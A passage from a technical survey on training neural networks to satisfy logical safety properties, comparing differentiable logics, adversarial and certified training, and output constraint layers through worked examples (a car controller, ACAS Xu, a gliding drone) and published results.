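The score counts as true although neither part holds. Property 3 of ACAS Xu is even more prone to this error because it is a disjunction of four alternatives. If "clear of conflict" beats each of the other four pieces of advice by 0.1, the property fails, but its QLL value is −0.18, which counts as true.

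An engineer can correct for this by requiring a disjunction of n alternatives to score at most −(log n)/p, which is −0.28 for Property 3 at p = 5. A larger p also shrinks the error. If two alternatives are each violated by 0.1, the score is positive once p exceeds about 7, though smaller violations can still be missed. The right p depends on the units, because multiplying every score by ten makes the logic behave as if p were ten times as large. "Not" needs the same care as "or", since negating a conjunction turns it into a disjunction.

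Flinkow and colleagues prove an exact match between the score and the truth of the property only for infinite p, where the connectives become the maximum and minimum and lose shadow-lifting. In the soft version used in training, a negative score proves that the property holds only if the formula consists of comparisons joined by "and", and only for the input used to compute the score.

### The adequacy theorem

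Unlike DL2's theorem, Capucci and colleagues' result for QLL covers every value of the loss. It relies on an unusual proof system in which each proof has a numerical strength, called its validity.

A proof starts from axioms that carry numbers, and each step combines the numbers of its premises with a fixed operation. For instance, at p = 1, a proof that "A or A" implies A combines two axioms of strength 1 as 1/(1/1 + 1/1), which gives a validity of 1/2. The provability of a statement is the highest validity that its proofs can reach. To reason about a network, Capucci and colleagues turn its outputs at one particular input into axioms. Their adequacy theorem then states that, for any p:

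provability of the specification = e^(−loss)

In the car example, a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a provability of 0.86, a loss of 0 to 1, and a loss of −0.25 to 1.28. Every reduction in the loss raises the provability, so minimising the loss is logically justified even when training never brings it to zero.

The theorem equates two calculations based on the same outputs, so it doesn't imply that gradient descent will find a low loss. Capucci and colleagues also derive a yes-or-no version, in which a specification counts as satisfied if its provability is above 0. This is too weak for safety, because any finite loss gives a provability above 0. For example, a car predicted to reach the edge of the road, at s = 3, has a loss of 1.75 and a provability of 0.17, so the specification counts as satisfied. The useful threshold is 1, although the problem with "or" described above still applies.

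The result also applies only to propositional formulas, which contain no "for all" over a continuous region. The theorem therefore does not cover robustness for every image in a box or the car's property for every pair of readings. As with DL2, a search has to pick an input from the region, and the theorem applies only to the formula at that input. Capucci and colleagues hope to add quantifiers to QLL that work as integrals, so that one logic could describe both the worst case over a region and the average over a data set.

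Networks trained with QLL had the highest verified rates in most of Flinkow and colleagues' tests, but the tests could not separate the effect of the unlimited range of values from that of the softened maximum and minimum. Flinkow and colleagues say their biggest theoretical limitation is that they cannot adequately explain QLL's performance. In particular, they have not proved a bound that links the loss measured on a trained network to whether the network satisfies the exact specification. Such a bound would be valuable because calculating a loss takes far less computation than running a verifier. They expect that finding one will require the extension to quantifiers.

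## Training on the worst inputs without losing the task

A logical loss measures the violation of a property at one input, whichever logic produces the loss. The car's property covers every pair of readings between −3.25 and 3.25, so training also needs a way to choose which pairs to compute the loss on. The usual choice is the pair with the largest loss, because if the property holds there, it holds everywhere in the region.

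### The objective

Let T be the task loss, L the logical loss and λ the logical weight, a number that sets how much the property counts. Property-driven training then looks for network weights that minimise:

average over the data of [ T + λ · (the largest L at any input in the region) ]

This is a min-max problem. An inner search looks for the input that maximises L, and gradient descent then changes the network to minimise the total. Madry and colleagues introduced this formulation for robust image classifiers in 2018, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Their method, adversarial training, searches for the input with the largest task loss. According to Vehicle's tutorial, this trains for only one property, a particular kind of robustness. Using a logical loss in the search extends the method to other properties.

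A simpler remedy is to add random points from each box to the training data, with the label of the original image. According to the tutorial, some of these labels will be wrong if the true boundary between two classes runs through the box. If two boxes with different labels overlap, the new data can contain contradictory labels. A condition such as "the output changes by at most 0.05" avoids these problems because it needs no label for the new point.

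### One round of training

Fischer and colleagues' algorithm for DL2 separates the conditions on the inputs from the conditions on the outputs, and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example, use PGD to search the input region for a point that violates the output condition.
3. Compute the logical loss at the points found, add the task loss, and update the network's weights.

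If a property concerns only the training examples, there is no region to search, and the program computes the loss directly.

For the car, suppose the controller is −ax + y, where a is the only trainable weight. The predicted next position is then:

s = −ax + y + 2x − y = (2 − a)x

At a = 1.5, this gives s = 0.5x, which is safe when x is between −2.5 and 2.5. If the recorded drives stay near the centre of the road, the logical loss is zero at every recorded pair, so training on those pairs alone would never correct the controller. Random points are better but unreliable. About 77% of the region is safe, so ten random points would all miss the violation about 7% of the time.

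PGD follows the slope instead. Starting from x = 1 with a step size of 1, it moves to 2, then 3, then 4. The last point is outside the region, so the projection moves it back to 3.25. At that point, s = 1.625, which exceeds the limit of 1.25 by 0.375.

At this point the logical loss is 3.25(2 − a) − 1.25, and its slope with respect to a is −3.25. One gradient step of size 0.05 therefore raises a by 0.1625 to 1.6625. The worst value of s falls to about 1.10, so the property now holds for every pair of readings. In a real network with many weights, correcting one point can create a violation elsewhere, so the program searches again for every batch.

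### What the search should follow

In the example, the search followed the slope of s. The DL2 loss has no slope to follow at x = 1, where the property holds.

This is why Fischer and colleagues minimise the loss of the negated property, here "s is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25". Inside the band, this loss is (1.25 − s)(1.25 + s). It equals 1.3125 at x = 1 and falls as x grows, so the search moves outwards. However, the loss reaches zero at the first counterexample, so a search with steps of 1 stops at x = 3, where the violation is 0.25, before reaching the worst point.

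Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, say that minimising the loss of the negation is equivalent to maximising the loss of the property. The two have the same aim, but in DL2 their slopes differ, so a gradient search can succeed with one and stall with the other. Using |s| − 1.25 as the search objective, without cutting it off at zero, solves both problems. All three searches can still get stuck if they start at x = 0, so it helps to start from several random points.

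Separating the input conditions also makes the search easier. If they stayed in the search loss, the loss would be the sum of a point's distance from the region and the amount by which the output condition still holds. These two terms can have very different scales, and Fischer and colleagues note that gradient methods then tend to reduce one and neglect the other. Projecting points back into the region removes the first term. For a box, projection replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. DL2 also handles balls and line segments, which have fast projections too.

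Vehicle calls the component that performs the search a sampler. The default sampler uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value up or down by the same amount, depending on the sign of the gradient for that value. According to Vehicle's documentation, it uses ten samples and five steps by default and infers the step size from the region's limits. These defaults are convenient for a first attempt, but five steps may be too few for an image with hundreds of pixels. Users can supply a different sampler for each variable.

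### The cost of searching

Every search step requires another calculation through the network. Fischer and colleagues put the overhead at roughly 2 times the usual training time for conditions on training data and 10 times for conditions over regions. Their detailed timings, in seconds per pass through the training data, vary much more:

| Condition | Ordinary training | DL2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
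| Fashion-MNIST: robustness, data only | 7.24 | 12.58 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10: robustness, data only | 40.04 | 100.97 | 2.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST: blending, line | 13.5 | 30.62 | 2.3 |
| MNIST: Lipschitz, region | 12.2 | 67.79 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10: robustness, region | 40.78 | 418.62 | 10.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST: Lipschitz, region | 7.58 | 401.4 | 53 |
| MNIST: robustness, region | 14.23 | 866.19 | 61 |

The number of search steps explains much of the variation, but not all of it. The robustness search took 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 50 on MNIST, but the two Lipschitz searches in the table differ even though both took 50 steps.

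Conditions on training data can add almost no overhead. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, the program reused the outputs already computed for the task loss. A pass through the CIFAR-10 data took 3.4 seconds with or without DL2, and at most 4.1 seconds with a fuzzy logic.

### Boxes of any shape

Most experiments with DL2 searched boxes around an image that had the same width in every dimension. Sensor readings need more flexible regions, because a distance in metres and an angle in radians have different ranges. In 2025 Flinkow and colleagues combined differentiable logics with a search over boxes that have separate limits for each input. An input without stated limits keeps its full range. The box can surround a data point or, as in ACAS Xu, cover a fixed range of readings.

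An "and" between input conditions becomes the overlap of two regions, an "or" becomes their union, and a "not" becomes everything outside the region. The overlap of two boxes is a box, but their union usually isn't. Since the software stores one lower and one upper limit per input, an engineer would have to search the parts of a union separately.

It is easy to specify the wrong box. One ACAS Xu property applies when the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, but Flinkow and colleagues' worked example lists 60 as the lower limit, so the printed box contains the fast intruders instead of the slow ones. Training on it would run without an error message.

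### The drone experiment

Flinkow and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gliding drone modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should descend along the line y = −x. A neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units controls it. The network's six inputs are two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the horizontal and vertical position. Its output is the position of the centre of mass, which ranges from 0.181 to 0.193.

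They trained for four properties:

1. If the drone is far above the path, the output is at least 0.187, which pitches it down.
2. If it is close to the path at a suitable pitch angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. If it is just above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187, which pitches it up.
4. Close to the path, the output changes by at most 0.3 times the distance between two inputs.

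The search used 50 steps from each of 80 random starting points. The error is the root mean square error on the test data, as a percentage of the output range. Ordinary training had an error of 3.0%.

| Property | Attack pass rate, ordinary (%) | Attack pass rate, DL2 (%) | Attack pass rate, fuzzy (%) | Error, DL2 (%) | Error, fuzzy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.38 | 98.44 | 98.44 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
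| 2 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 82.81 to 85.94 | 8.6 | 9.0 to 9.4 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 92.19 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 71.88 | 93.75 | 15.4 | 18.0 |

Property-driven training removed most of the violations the search could find, but the error roughly doubled for property 1 and rose five- or sixfold for property 4. A controller that always returned 0.187 would satisfy all four properties but be useless for steering, and the task loss is the only part of the objective that rules it out.

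The comparison between logics is weaker evidence, because all the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests there were only 64 test cases. For property 2, DL2's lead over the weakest fuzzy logics would then be eight cases. When tested at random points, every network trained with a logic satisfied its property in 100% of cases, so random testing again missed the remaining violations.

The boxes also changed the properties. Whether a drone is "close to the path" depends on its horizontal and vertical positions together, and a box cannot express that dependence. Flinkow and colleagues instead fix the permitted heights from the position of a data point, but their definition, as printed, leaves the horizontal position of the new point free. For a data point at x = 10, the box contains a drone at x = 40 and y = −10, which is 30 metres above the path. The printed condition for "moving fast"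 is a speed of at most −0.3, while the listed speeds run from 0.97 to 3.49, so the box for property 3 would be empty. The −0.3 may be a misprint or a value on a different scale.

On MNIST, with the demanding robustness condition described earlier, training with DL2 raised the attack pass rate from 0.49% to 92.38% and lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%. Training with a fuzzy logic instead gave almost the same pass rate, 92.18%, but lowered accuracy to 86.27%, so the pass rate alone would not have distinguished the two networks.

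### Choosing the logical weight

The car shows what λ does. Suppose the recorded drives come from a driver who steers with a = 1.5, so the task loss is (a − 1.5)². The worst-case logical loss is 5.25 − 3.25a until it reaches zero at a ≈ 1.615. For a below that value, the total is:

(a − 1.5)² + λ(5.25 − 3.25a)

With λ = 0.05, the minimum is at a ≈ 1.581, so training ends with the worst pair of readings still exceeding the limit by 0.11. Once λ is above about 0.071, the minimum is at a ≈ 1.615, where s is exactly 1.25 at the edge of the region. Increasing λ further doesn't move the minimum, so getting s strictly below 1.25 requires a slightly narrower band.

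The threshold of 0.071 depends on the data and the units. Measuring s in centimetres would reduce it a hundredfold. Nobody can calculate it in advance for a real network, and there are several ways to choose λ.

Fischer and colleagues fixed λ, the weight on the logical loss, at values from 0.01 to 0.2 in their experiments with labelled data and at 0.6 in the one with partly labelled data. Vehicle's examples multiply the task loss and the logical loss by 0.5 each, which corresponds to λ = 1. Some papers attach λ to the task loss instead, so a value copied from one paper to another can have the opposite effect.

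*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* tried values of λ from 0 to 10 for every combination of data set and logic. The best value on CIFAR-10 was 0.4 for DL2 and 10 for one of the fuzzy implications. Accuracy and constraint accuracy varied irregularly with λ, so results at two values were a poor guide to results at a value in between. Short trial runs did not reliably predict the results of long ones either.

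The paper warns that a poor λ can make a logic expected to do badly beat one expected to do well. Even with tuned weights, some differences were small. On CIFAR-10, the Gödel R-implication, which never changes the "if" part of a rule, reached a constraint accuracy of 81.56% at λ = 1.2, while the product S-implication reached 80.51% at λ = 0.8. Comparing them at the same λ could easily have favoured either.

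For their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues replaced the manual search with GradNorm, a method that adjusts the weights of several losses during training. It penalises gradients that are too large or too small, so that the network makes progress on all losses at a similar rate. Unlike in the 2023 experiments, they also used PGD to find violations outside the training data.

The ranking changed. In 2023, for a rule about groups of traffic signs, DL2 had done slightly better than the fuzzy logics, and Gödel logic had the lowest constraint accuracy of the five. In 2024, Gödel logic did best on the same kind of rule. The new search and other changes to the set-up may have contributed, so this does not isolate the effect of λ. For three of the tests, the table compares ordinary training with the logic that did best:

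| Test | Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Constraint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs: groups | Ordinary | 56.73 | 22.15 |
| | Gödel | 34.76 | 99.39 |
| CIFAR-100: groups | Ordinary | 32.16 | 45.49 |
| | Product | 25.62 | 72.75 |
| CIFAR-10: similar classes | Ordinary | 59.50 | 72.15 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 54.34 | 97.38 |

No logic was best in every test. Łukasiewicz logic did best in the last one, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered constraint accuracy from 45.49% to 14.41%. Flinkow and colleagues concluded that strong slopes seemed to matter more than shadow-lifting or other theoretical properties. They suggested studying which logic suits each kind of condition instead of looking for one that is best for all of them.

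GradNorm keeps the sum of its two weights at 2, and it could become unstable when one loss had little room left to improve. In one MNIST run, the logical weight became negative, so training rewarded violations, and constraint accuracy later dropped sharply. Flinkow and colleagues recommend stopping the run before this happens.

**Matching gradient norms.** In their 2026 experiments with QLL, Flinkow and colleagues set λ in proportion to the size of the task gradient divided by the size of the logical gradient. Multiplying the logical loss by 100 then makes no difference, because λ shrinks by the same factor. But the ratio is undefined when the logical gradient is zero, which happens in DL2 whenever the property holds at every point found, so a program needs a rule for that case. The gradients can also cancel. In the car example, they point in opposite directions between a = 1.5 and a = 1.615,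 so if λ makes them exactly equal in size, training stops before the property holds. In a network with many weights, the gradients are unlikely to be exact opposites, but they can still partly cancel.

**Multipliers.** An engineer can also state the property as a constraint: minimise the task loss, provided that the worst logical loss is at most a tolerance τ. The program then adjusts λ, here called a multiplier, after each round:

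new λ = max(0, λ + r · (worst logical loss − τ))

The constant r sets how fast λ changes. For the car, let r = 0.1 and τ = 0. Starting from λ = 0.05, the remaining violation of 0.111 raises λ to 0.061. After the next round, the violation is 0.052 and λ rises to 0.066. λ keeps rising towards 0.071, the smallest weight that removes the violation, so nobody has to guess that weight.

This makes the priority explicit, since λ keeps growing as long as the search finds violations above τ. It does not guarantee success in a neural network, because gradient descent may not find the best weights for a given λ. A weak search would also underestimate the loss and leave λ too low. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, which found that enforcing hard constraints during training had no practical advantage over adding a penalty to the loss.

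### Signs that training is failing

A fall in prediction accuracy is the easiest failure to notice if somebody measures it. In the traffic-sign test, the network reached a constraint accuracy of 99.39% but recognised only about a third of the signs. Many papers select the training round with the highest product of the two accuracies, but a gain in one can still offset a large loss in the other. For a safety property, setting a minimum for each is more sensible.

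A logical loss of zero may mean that the property holds, or only that the search was too weak to find the remaining counterexamples. One check is to attack the network with a stronger search than the one used in training, using more steps, more starting points and different step sizes. If the attack pass rate falls, the training search was missing violations. If it doesn't fall, the network has passed a harder test, but only a proof can rule out counterexamples.

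A stalled search can produce the same reassuring zero. Recording how far the points move and whether their loss rises helps detect this. If the points stay where they started, the slope may be zero, as it was for the car at x = 1, or the step size may be too small. If they jump between opposite sides of the box, the steps may be too large. To reduce step-size problems, the 2025 framework uses a version of AutoPGD, which adjusts the step size automatically.

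### Certified training

PGD can only underestimate the largest loss in a region, because it may miss the worst input. Certified training instead calculates an upper bound on that loss. The most common method, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes the whole box through the network and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every unit.

Take a unit that computes 2u − 3v + 1, where u lies between 0 and 1 and v between 0.2 and 0.4. The result is lowest when u is low and v is high, and highest when u is high and v is low:

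- lower limit: 2 · 0 − 3 · 0.4 + 1 = −0.2
- upper limit: 2 · 1 − 3 · 0.2 + 1 = 2.4

Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit's output therefore lies between 0 and 2.4, and the next layer takes this range as its input. The resulting limits on the final outputs hold for every input in the box. These limits can be differentiated with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent can directly reduce the worst loss they allow.

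The method fits properties that compare outputs with fixed numbers or with each other over a box. It can also be combined with DL2, whose sums and products of losses never fall when one of the losses rises. Inserting an upper limit on the loss for each comparison therefore gives an upper limit for the whole formula. If that limit is zero, the property holds throughout the box, except that strict inequalities may fail where the two sides are equal. For an "or", however, the limit is zero only if a single alternative holds everywhere in the box. In Property 3 of ACAS Xu, "weak left" might beat "clear of conflict" in one part of the region, while "weak right" beats it in the rest. The property would then hold even though the limit was positive. Dividing the region into smaller boxes can solve this.

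Properties that link the output to the input are harder to handle. For the car at a = 1.5, intervals give the controller's output, −1.5x + y, a range of ±8.125 and the rest of the sum, 2x − y, a range of ±9.75. Adding them gives s a range of ±17.875, although its true range is ±1.625, because the calculation ignores that both parts contain the same readings. Training on this limit would make the controller worse. The limit shrinks as a falls towards zero, but at a = 0 the predicted position is 2x, which can be as far as 6.5 from the centre line. For this controller, simplifying the sum to (2 − a)x before calculating the limits solves the problem. A network with hidden layers does not simplify so easily, so it would need small boxes or a method that tracks how the quantities depend on each other.

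*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes zonotopes and polyhedra, shapes with slanted sides, as tighter than boxes but requiring more computation. It cites a 2025 method by Koller and colleagues that uses such shapes during training, but notes that tighter limits do not necessarily improve certified training. Kaulen and colleagues likewise report that methods based on plain intervals currently give the best results, even though their limits are fairly loose.

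Networks trained this way usually lose a lot of accuracy, so two newer methods combine intervals with PGD. SABR uses PGD to choose a promising point and propagates a smaller box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss at the point PGD finds and the upper bound on the loss computed with intervals. Both improve accuracy, but SABR's loss no longer covers the whole region and a low MTL-IBP average does not prove the property, so a verifier still has to check the finished network.

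Kaulen and colleagues compared these methods with older ones after tuning each for many balances between accuracy and proven robustness. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, SABR generally gave the highest accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest verified rates, though by a small margin. At 8/255, plain IBP from 2018 was still among the best methods when accuracy had priority. Kaulen and colleagues confirmed a 2025 finding by Mao and colleagues that all the methods reach about the same verified rate at this size, and they conclude that progress on larger regions has stalled. They also found that published results looked better than they were because researchers commonly tuned their methods on the test images.

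These regions are small compared with those in DL2's robustness experiments on CIFAR-10, which allowed changes of 0.3, almost ten times 8/255. DL2 reported a constraint accuracy of 99.95% with no loss of prediction accuracy. Certified training falls far short of these results even at 8/255, which is another reason to doubt that DL2's test measured whether labels stayed the same.

Most of this research concerns the robustness of image classifiers. One exception is in control, where *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) cites a 2024 method of certified training for Lyapunov-stable controllers. To show that such a controller is stable, engineers use a function, similar to energy, that keeps falling until the system settles. The method uses branch-and-bound, which divides a region into smaller parts where the limits are too loose. Combining certified training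 with general logical properties is still mostly a proposal, and in 2025 Flinkow and colleagues listed this as future work for their framework.

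## Building the property into the output layer

An engineer still has to check a network after certified training. For some properties, a constraint layer removes the need for this check by adding a final step that turns any output of the network into a permitted one.

### Clamping the car's correction

At readings x = 1 and y = 0.5, the car's predicted next position is the controller's output plus 1.5, so the output must lie strictly between −2.75 and −0.25. The layer replaces a raw output of −0.1, which is too high, with a value just below −0.25, and leaves a raw output of −1 unchanged. It recalculates both limits for every pair of readings, so the property always holds and nobody has to search for counterexamples. The proof that the car stays on the road therefore covers the clamped controller too.

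The guarantee now depends on a few lines of code being correct. The code needs a number for "just below". Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, suggest replacing "greater than 0" with "at least ε", where ε reflects the computer's precision. The layer must also read x and y in metres. If it received the rescaled readings 0.625 and 0.5625, it would allow outputs between −1.9375 and 0.5625, including the −0.1.

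There must also be a permitted output for every input. At x = 3.25 and y = −3.25, the correction must lie between −11 and −8.5. If the steering can change the car's sideways velocity by at most 5, no output can satisfy both limits.

Enforcing property 3 of ACAS Xu takes little more code. When the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the layer checks whether "clear of conflict" has the lowest score and, if so, raises that score just above the next lowest. The aircraft then follows the advice that had the second-lowest score. The property holds, but the layer doesn't ensure that this advice is good, and the system can still report "clear of conflict" at a distance of 1,801, just outside the region the property covers.

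With several numerical outputs, the natural extension of clamping is to move the raw output to the nearest permitted point. *Pinet* (2025) describes a layer that does this for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. The set may change with the input, as the car's interval does. Many properties allow sets with gaps or concern labels instead of numbers, and these properties need other designs.

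### Renormalising probabilities over labels

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.6 to one label and 0.5 to another, and a rule forbids both from being true at once. Treating the labels as independent gives the probabilities in the middle column below. The layer sets the probability of "both" to zero and divides the other probabilities by 0.7, their sum.

| Labels present | Before the layer | After the layer |
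|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.30 | 0 |
| First only | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Second only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.29 |

This is the calculation in the Semantic Probabilistic Layer, which Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, designed for any propositional formula over true-or-false labels. For an input x and a combination of labels y:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

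Here q is the network's own distribution, c is 1 for permitted combinations and 0 for forbidden ones, and Z is the sum of q · c over all combinations. In the example, Z is 0.7. The distribution q can also represent correlations between labels, although it doesn't in the example.

The prediction must be the most probable combination of labels, because deciding each label separately can break the rule. For example, if the rule requires exactly one of three labels and their final probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, accepting every label above 0.5 would select none.

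Listing every combination becomes impossible quickly, since 50 labels have about 10¹⁵ of them. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compile the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For two labels with probabilities a and b, the circuit can compute:

Z = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)(b + (1 − b))

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The two terms cover "first without second" and "not first", so no combination is counted twice. Such a sum is an instance of weighted model counting, which reasoning engines also use. If the circuits for q and c divide up the labels in compatible ways, the calculation takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. The main risk is that the compiled formula can be enormous for complicated rules.

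Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on three tasks: finding the shortest path through a small grid, completing a person's ranking of sushi, and finding the cheapest route across a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft II. "Exact" is the percentage of completely correct answers, and "valid" is the percentage that obeyed the rules, such as by forming a connected path.

| Task | No layer: exact | No layer: valid | Semantic loss: exact | Semantic loss: valid | Layer: exact | Layer: valid |
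|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 5.6 | 7.0 | 28.5 | 75.2 | 37.6 | 100 |
| Sushi ranking | 1.0 | 2.7 | 15.0 | 69.8 | 20.8 | 100 |
| Warcraft route | 55.0 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 78.2 | 100 |

Semantic loss, which encodes the same rules as a training penalty, left many invalid answers on all three tasks. The last two columns also differ widely. With the layer, every sushi ranking was valid, but nearly four in five were wrong. The Warcraft network was slightly more accurate cell by cell without the layer, at 97.7% against 96.3%, which is possible because a route can be right in almost every cell and still have a gap.

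### Correcting labels one at a time

*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) also handles full propositional logic, but adjusts the labels' values directly instead of computing a distribution over combinations. It builds inference rules into the output layer and adapts the training loss to match. The layer works through the labels in a fixed order.

Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, a software package for such layers, give the example of a camera that reports whether an image contains a traffic light and whether it is red, yellow or green. Two of the requirements are that a traffic light has at least one colour and that it is not both red and yellow. Rules of this kind can be written as limits on later labels, given earlier ones:

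- yellow ≤ 1 − min(light, red)
- green ≥ min(light, 1 − red, 1 − yellow)

If "light" is 0.9 and "red" is 0.8, "yellow" can be at most 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the layer can never output "red" and "yellow" together.

The order of the labels affects the result. Suppose the network detects a traffic light but not its colour, and returns 0.9 for "light", 0.3 for red, 0.2 for yellow and 0.1 for green. The second rule raises green to min(0.9, 0.7, 0.8) = 0.7. The output is now consistent, but it indicates a green light although green was the least likely colour. Choosing the most probable permitted combination would have given red. An engineer using an ordered layer should therefore place the safest label last, so that such corrections raise that label.

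The adapted loss addresses a separate problem, which is that an ordinary loss applied after the layer can raise the score of a wrong label. For example, a layer can enforce the rule that every cat is an animal by setting "animal" to at least the value of "cat". If the network returns 0.6 for "cat" and 0.5 for "animal" on a photograph of a dog, the layer raises "animal" to 0.6. An ordinary loss on "animal" would then push "cat" up, because the 0.6 came from "cat". *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), which describes the predecessor of CCN+, uses a loss that trains the network to rely on a rule only when the labels in its "if" part are present.

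The layer applies the rules in one pass through the labels. Preparing the rules beforehand is harder, because the requirements can imply unstated rules that the layer must follow when it fixes the early labels. Eliminating variables one by one, a standard way to find these rules, can produce a number of rules that grows faster than any polynomial.

The best-known test is ROAD-R, a collection of driving videos with 243 logical requirements, one of which is that nothing can be both a pedestrian and a cyclist. According to *ROAD-R* (2022), one leading network broke the requirements at least 92% of the time. Stoian and colleagues report that CCN+ eliminated the violations and raised average precision, a measure of how well the network detects and labels objects, from 0.288 to 0.303.

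### Moving numbers into separate ranges

The Disjunctive Refinement Layer, by Stoian and Giunchiglia, applies the same label-by-label idea to numbers. It accepts any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", so the permitted set can have gaps or consist of separate pieces. In one of their examples, the last of five outputs, x₅, must be at least x₁ and at most x₄, and if it exceeds x₂ it must be at least x₃. With x₁ to x₄ equal to 1, 3, 6 and 9, the permitted values of x₅ run from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 9. The layer moves a raw value outside these ranges to the nearest boundary, so 4 becomes 3 and 5 becomes 6.

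The earlier outputs must have values that allow the later ones to satisfy the conditions. If x₁ were greater than x₄, no value of x₅ would satisfy them. Before training, a compiler eliminates x₅ from the conditions to get the requirements on the first four outputs: x₁ ≤ x₄, and either x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₃ ≤ x₄. It then eliminates x₄, and so on. The compiler does this only once, but the number of conditions can again grow very large. If the conditions contradict each other, the compiler reports it.

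Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer on networks that generate artificial tables of data, such as house sales in which homes in certain postal districts must cost more than $400,000. Across five networks and five data sets, between 7.1% and 100% of generated rows broke a rule without the layer, and none did with it. Generating 1,000 rows took 0.10 to 0.22 seconds with the layer and 0.05 to 0.15 seconds without it. Discarding bad rows and generating replacements was slower, and on the house sales, where every row broke a rule, it produced nothing in 24 hours.

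### Distributions over permitted regions

*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Semantic Probabilistic Layer to the same linear conditions on continuous outputs. Its Probabilistic Algebraic Layer returns a probability density that is zero outside the permitted region. The layer replaces the sum Z with an integral, and such integrals are very hard to compute in general.

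The layer makes them manageable by using polynomials whose coefficients come from the network. Suppose an output z may lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and the network proposes the density a + bz². Over the two permitted ranges, the constant 1 integrates to 2 and z² to 20/3, so the total is:

2a + (20/3)b

For a = 1 and b = 0.3, the total is 4, so the layer divides the density by 4. A different input changes a and b but not the numbers 2 and 20/3, so the program calculates those once, before training. The amount of computation grows with the number of pieces in the region, the degree of the polynomial and, most of all, the number of outputs.

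Kurscheidt and colleagues applied the layer to drone video of pedestrians, cyclists and cars on the Stanford campus. They marked the buildings and other obstacles by hand and trained networks to predict where someone would go next. An ordinary network that returned a mixture of bell curves placed 14% to 21% of its probability inside obstacles, and for some people as much as 70%. The layer placed none there and also gave the true positions a higher likelihood. The largest integral took 17 seconds on one graphics card. The predictions had only two coordinates, though. Each also covered a single position, so the line between two permitted positions could still cross an obstacle.

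### What happens to the gradient

Clamping can prevent the network from learning. If the recorded correction at x = 1 and y = 0.5 is −1.5, a raw output of −0.1 is wrong. But a nearby output such as −0.11 would be clamped to the same value, so the slope of the task loss with respect to the raw output is zero. This example then has no effect on training unless other examples move the raw output back into the permitted interval.

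With several outputs, moving to the nearest allowed point blocks only part of the gradient. Suppose u + v may be at most 1 and the network returns u = 1 and v = 1, which the layer corrects to 0.5 each. Training can still raise u and lower v, which moves the output along the boundary, but it cannot lower both, because lowering them equally leaves the corrected output unchanged. *DiffSlack* (2026), which describes a layer for curved boundaries, presents this filtering as helpful because it trains the network in directions compatible with the constraint. That is true when the best output lies on the boundary. When the best output lies well inside, as −1.5 does for the car, training has to move in the blocked direction to reach it.

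*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by mapping every raw output to a point strictly inside a convex set. For the car, a simple map of this kind is:

output = −2.75 + 2.5 · sigmoid(raw output)

A raw output of −0.1 becomes −1.56, and the slope there is 0.62. The slope is never zero, although it becomes small for extreme values. But the map has the disadvantage of also changing permitted outputs; for example, −0.5 becomes −1.81. Such a layer must be present during training and cannot be added to a finished controller.

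The two probabilistic layers don't have the clamp's flat regions. In the two-label example, if "first only" is correct, raising the first probability or lowering the second improves the result, even though the network gives substantial probability to a forbidden combination.

### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

A layer that leaves permitted outputs unchanged can be added to a trained network, even without access to its weights. If the permitted set is convex and contains the right answer, moving a forbidden output to the nearest permitted point always brings it closer to that answer. If the set has gaps, the move can increase the error. In the example with five outputs, if the right value of x₅ is 6 and the network returns 4, the layer moves it to 3 and the error rises from 2 to 3.

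Training with the layer could do better, because the network can adapt to the corrections. Stoian and colleagues report gains in three applications, including the one on ROAD-R, but they compared networks trained with a layer only to networks without one. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) added a comparison with an ordinary network whose outputs are corrected only after training. They used a solver, a program that searches for exact solutions, to replace each forbidden output with the closest permitted one. They also tried a sequential network that predicts each label using the earlier ones but is never given the rules.

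The tasks had 15 true-or-false labels and randomly generated rules. The last three columns give the change in accuracy compared with the ordinary network, in per cent.

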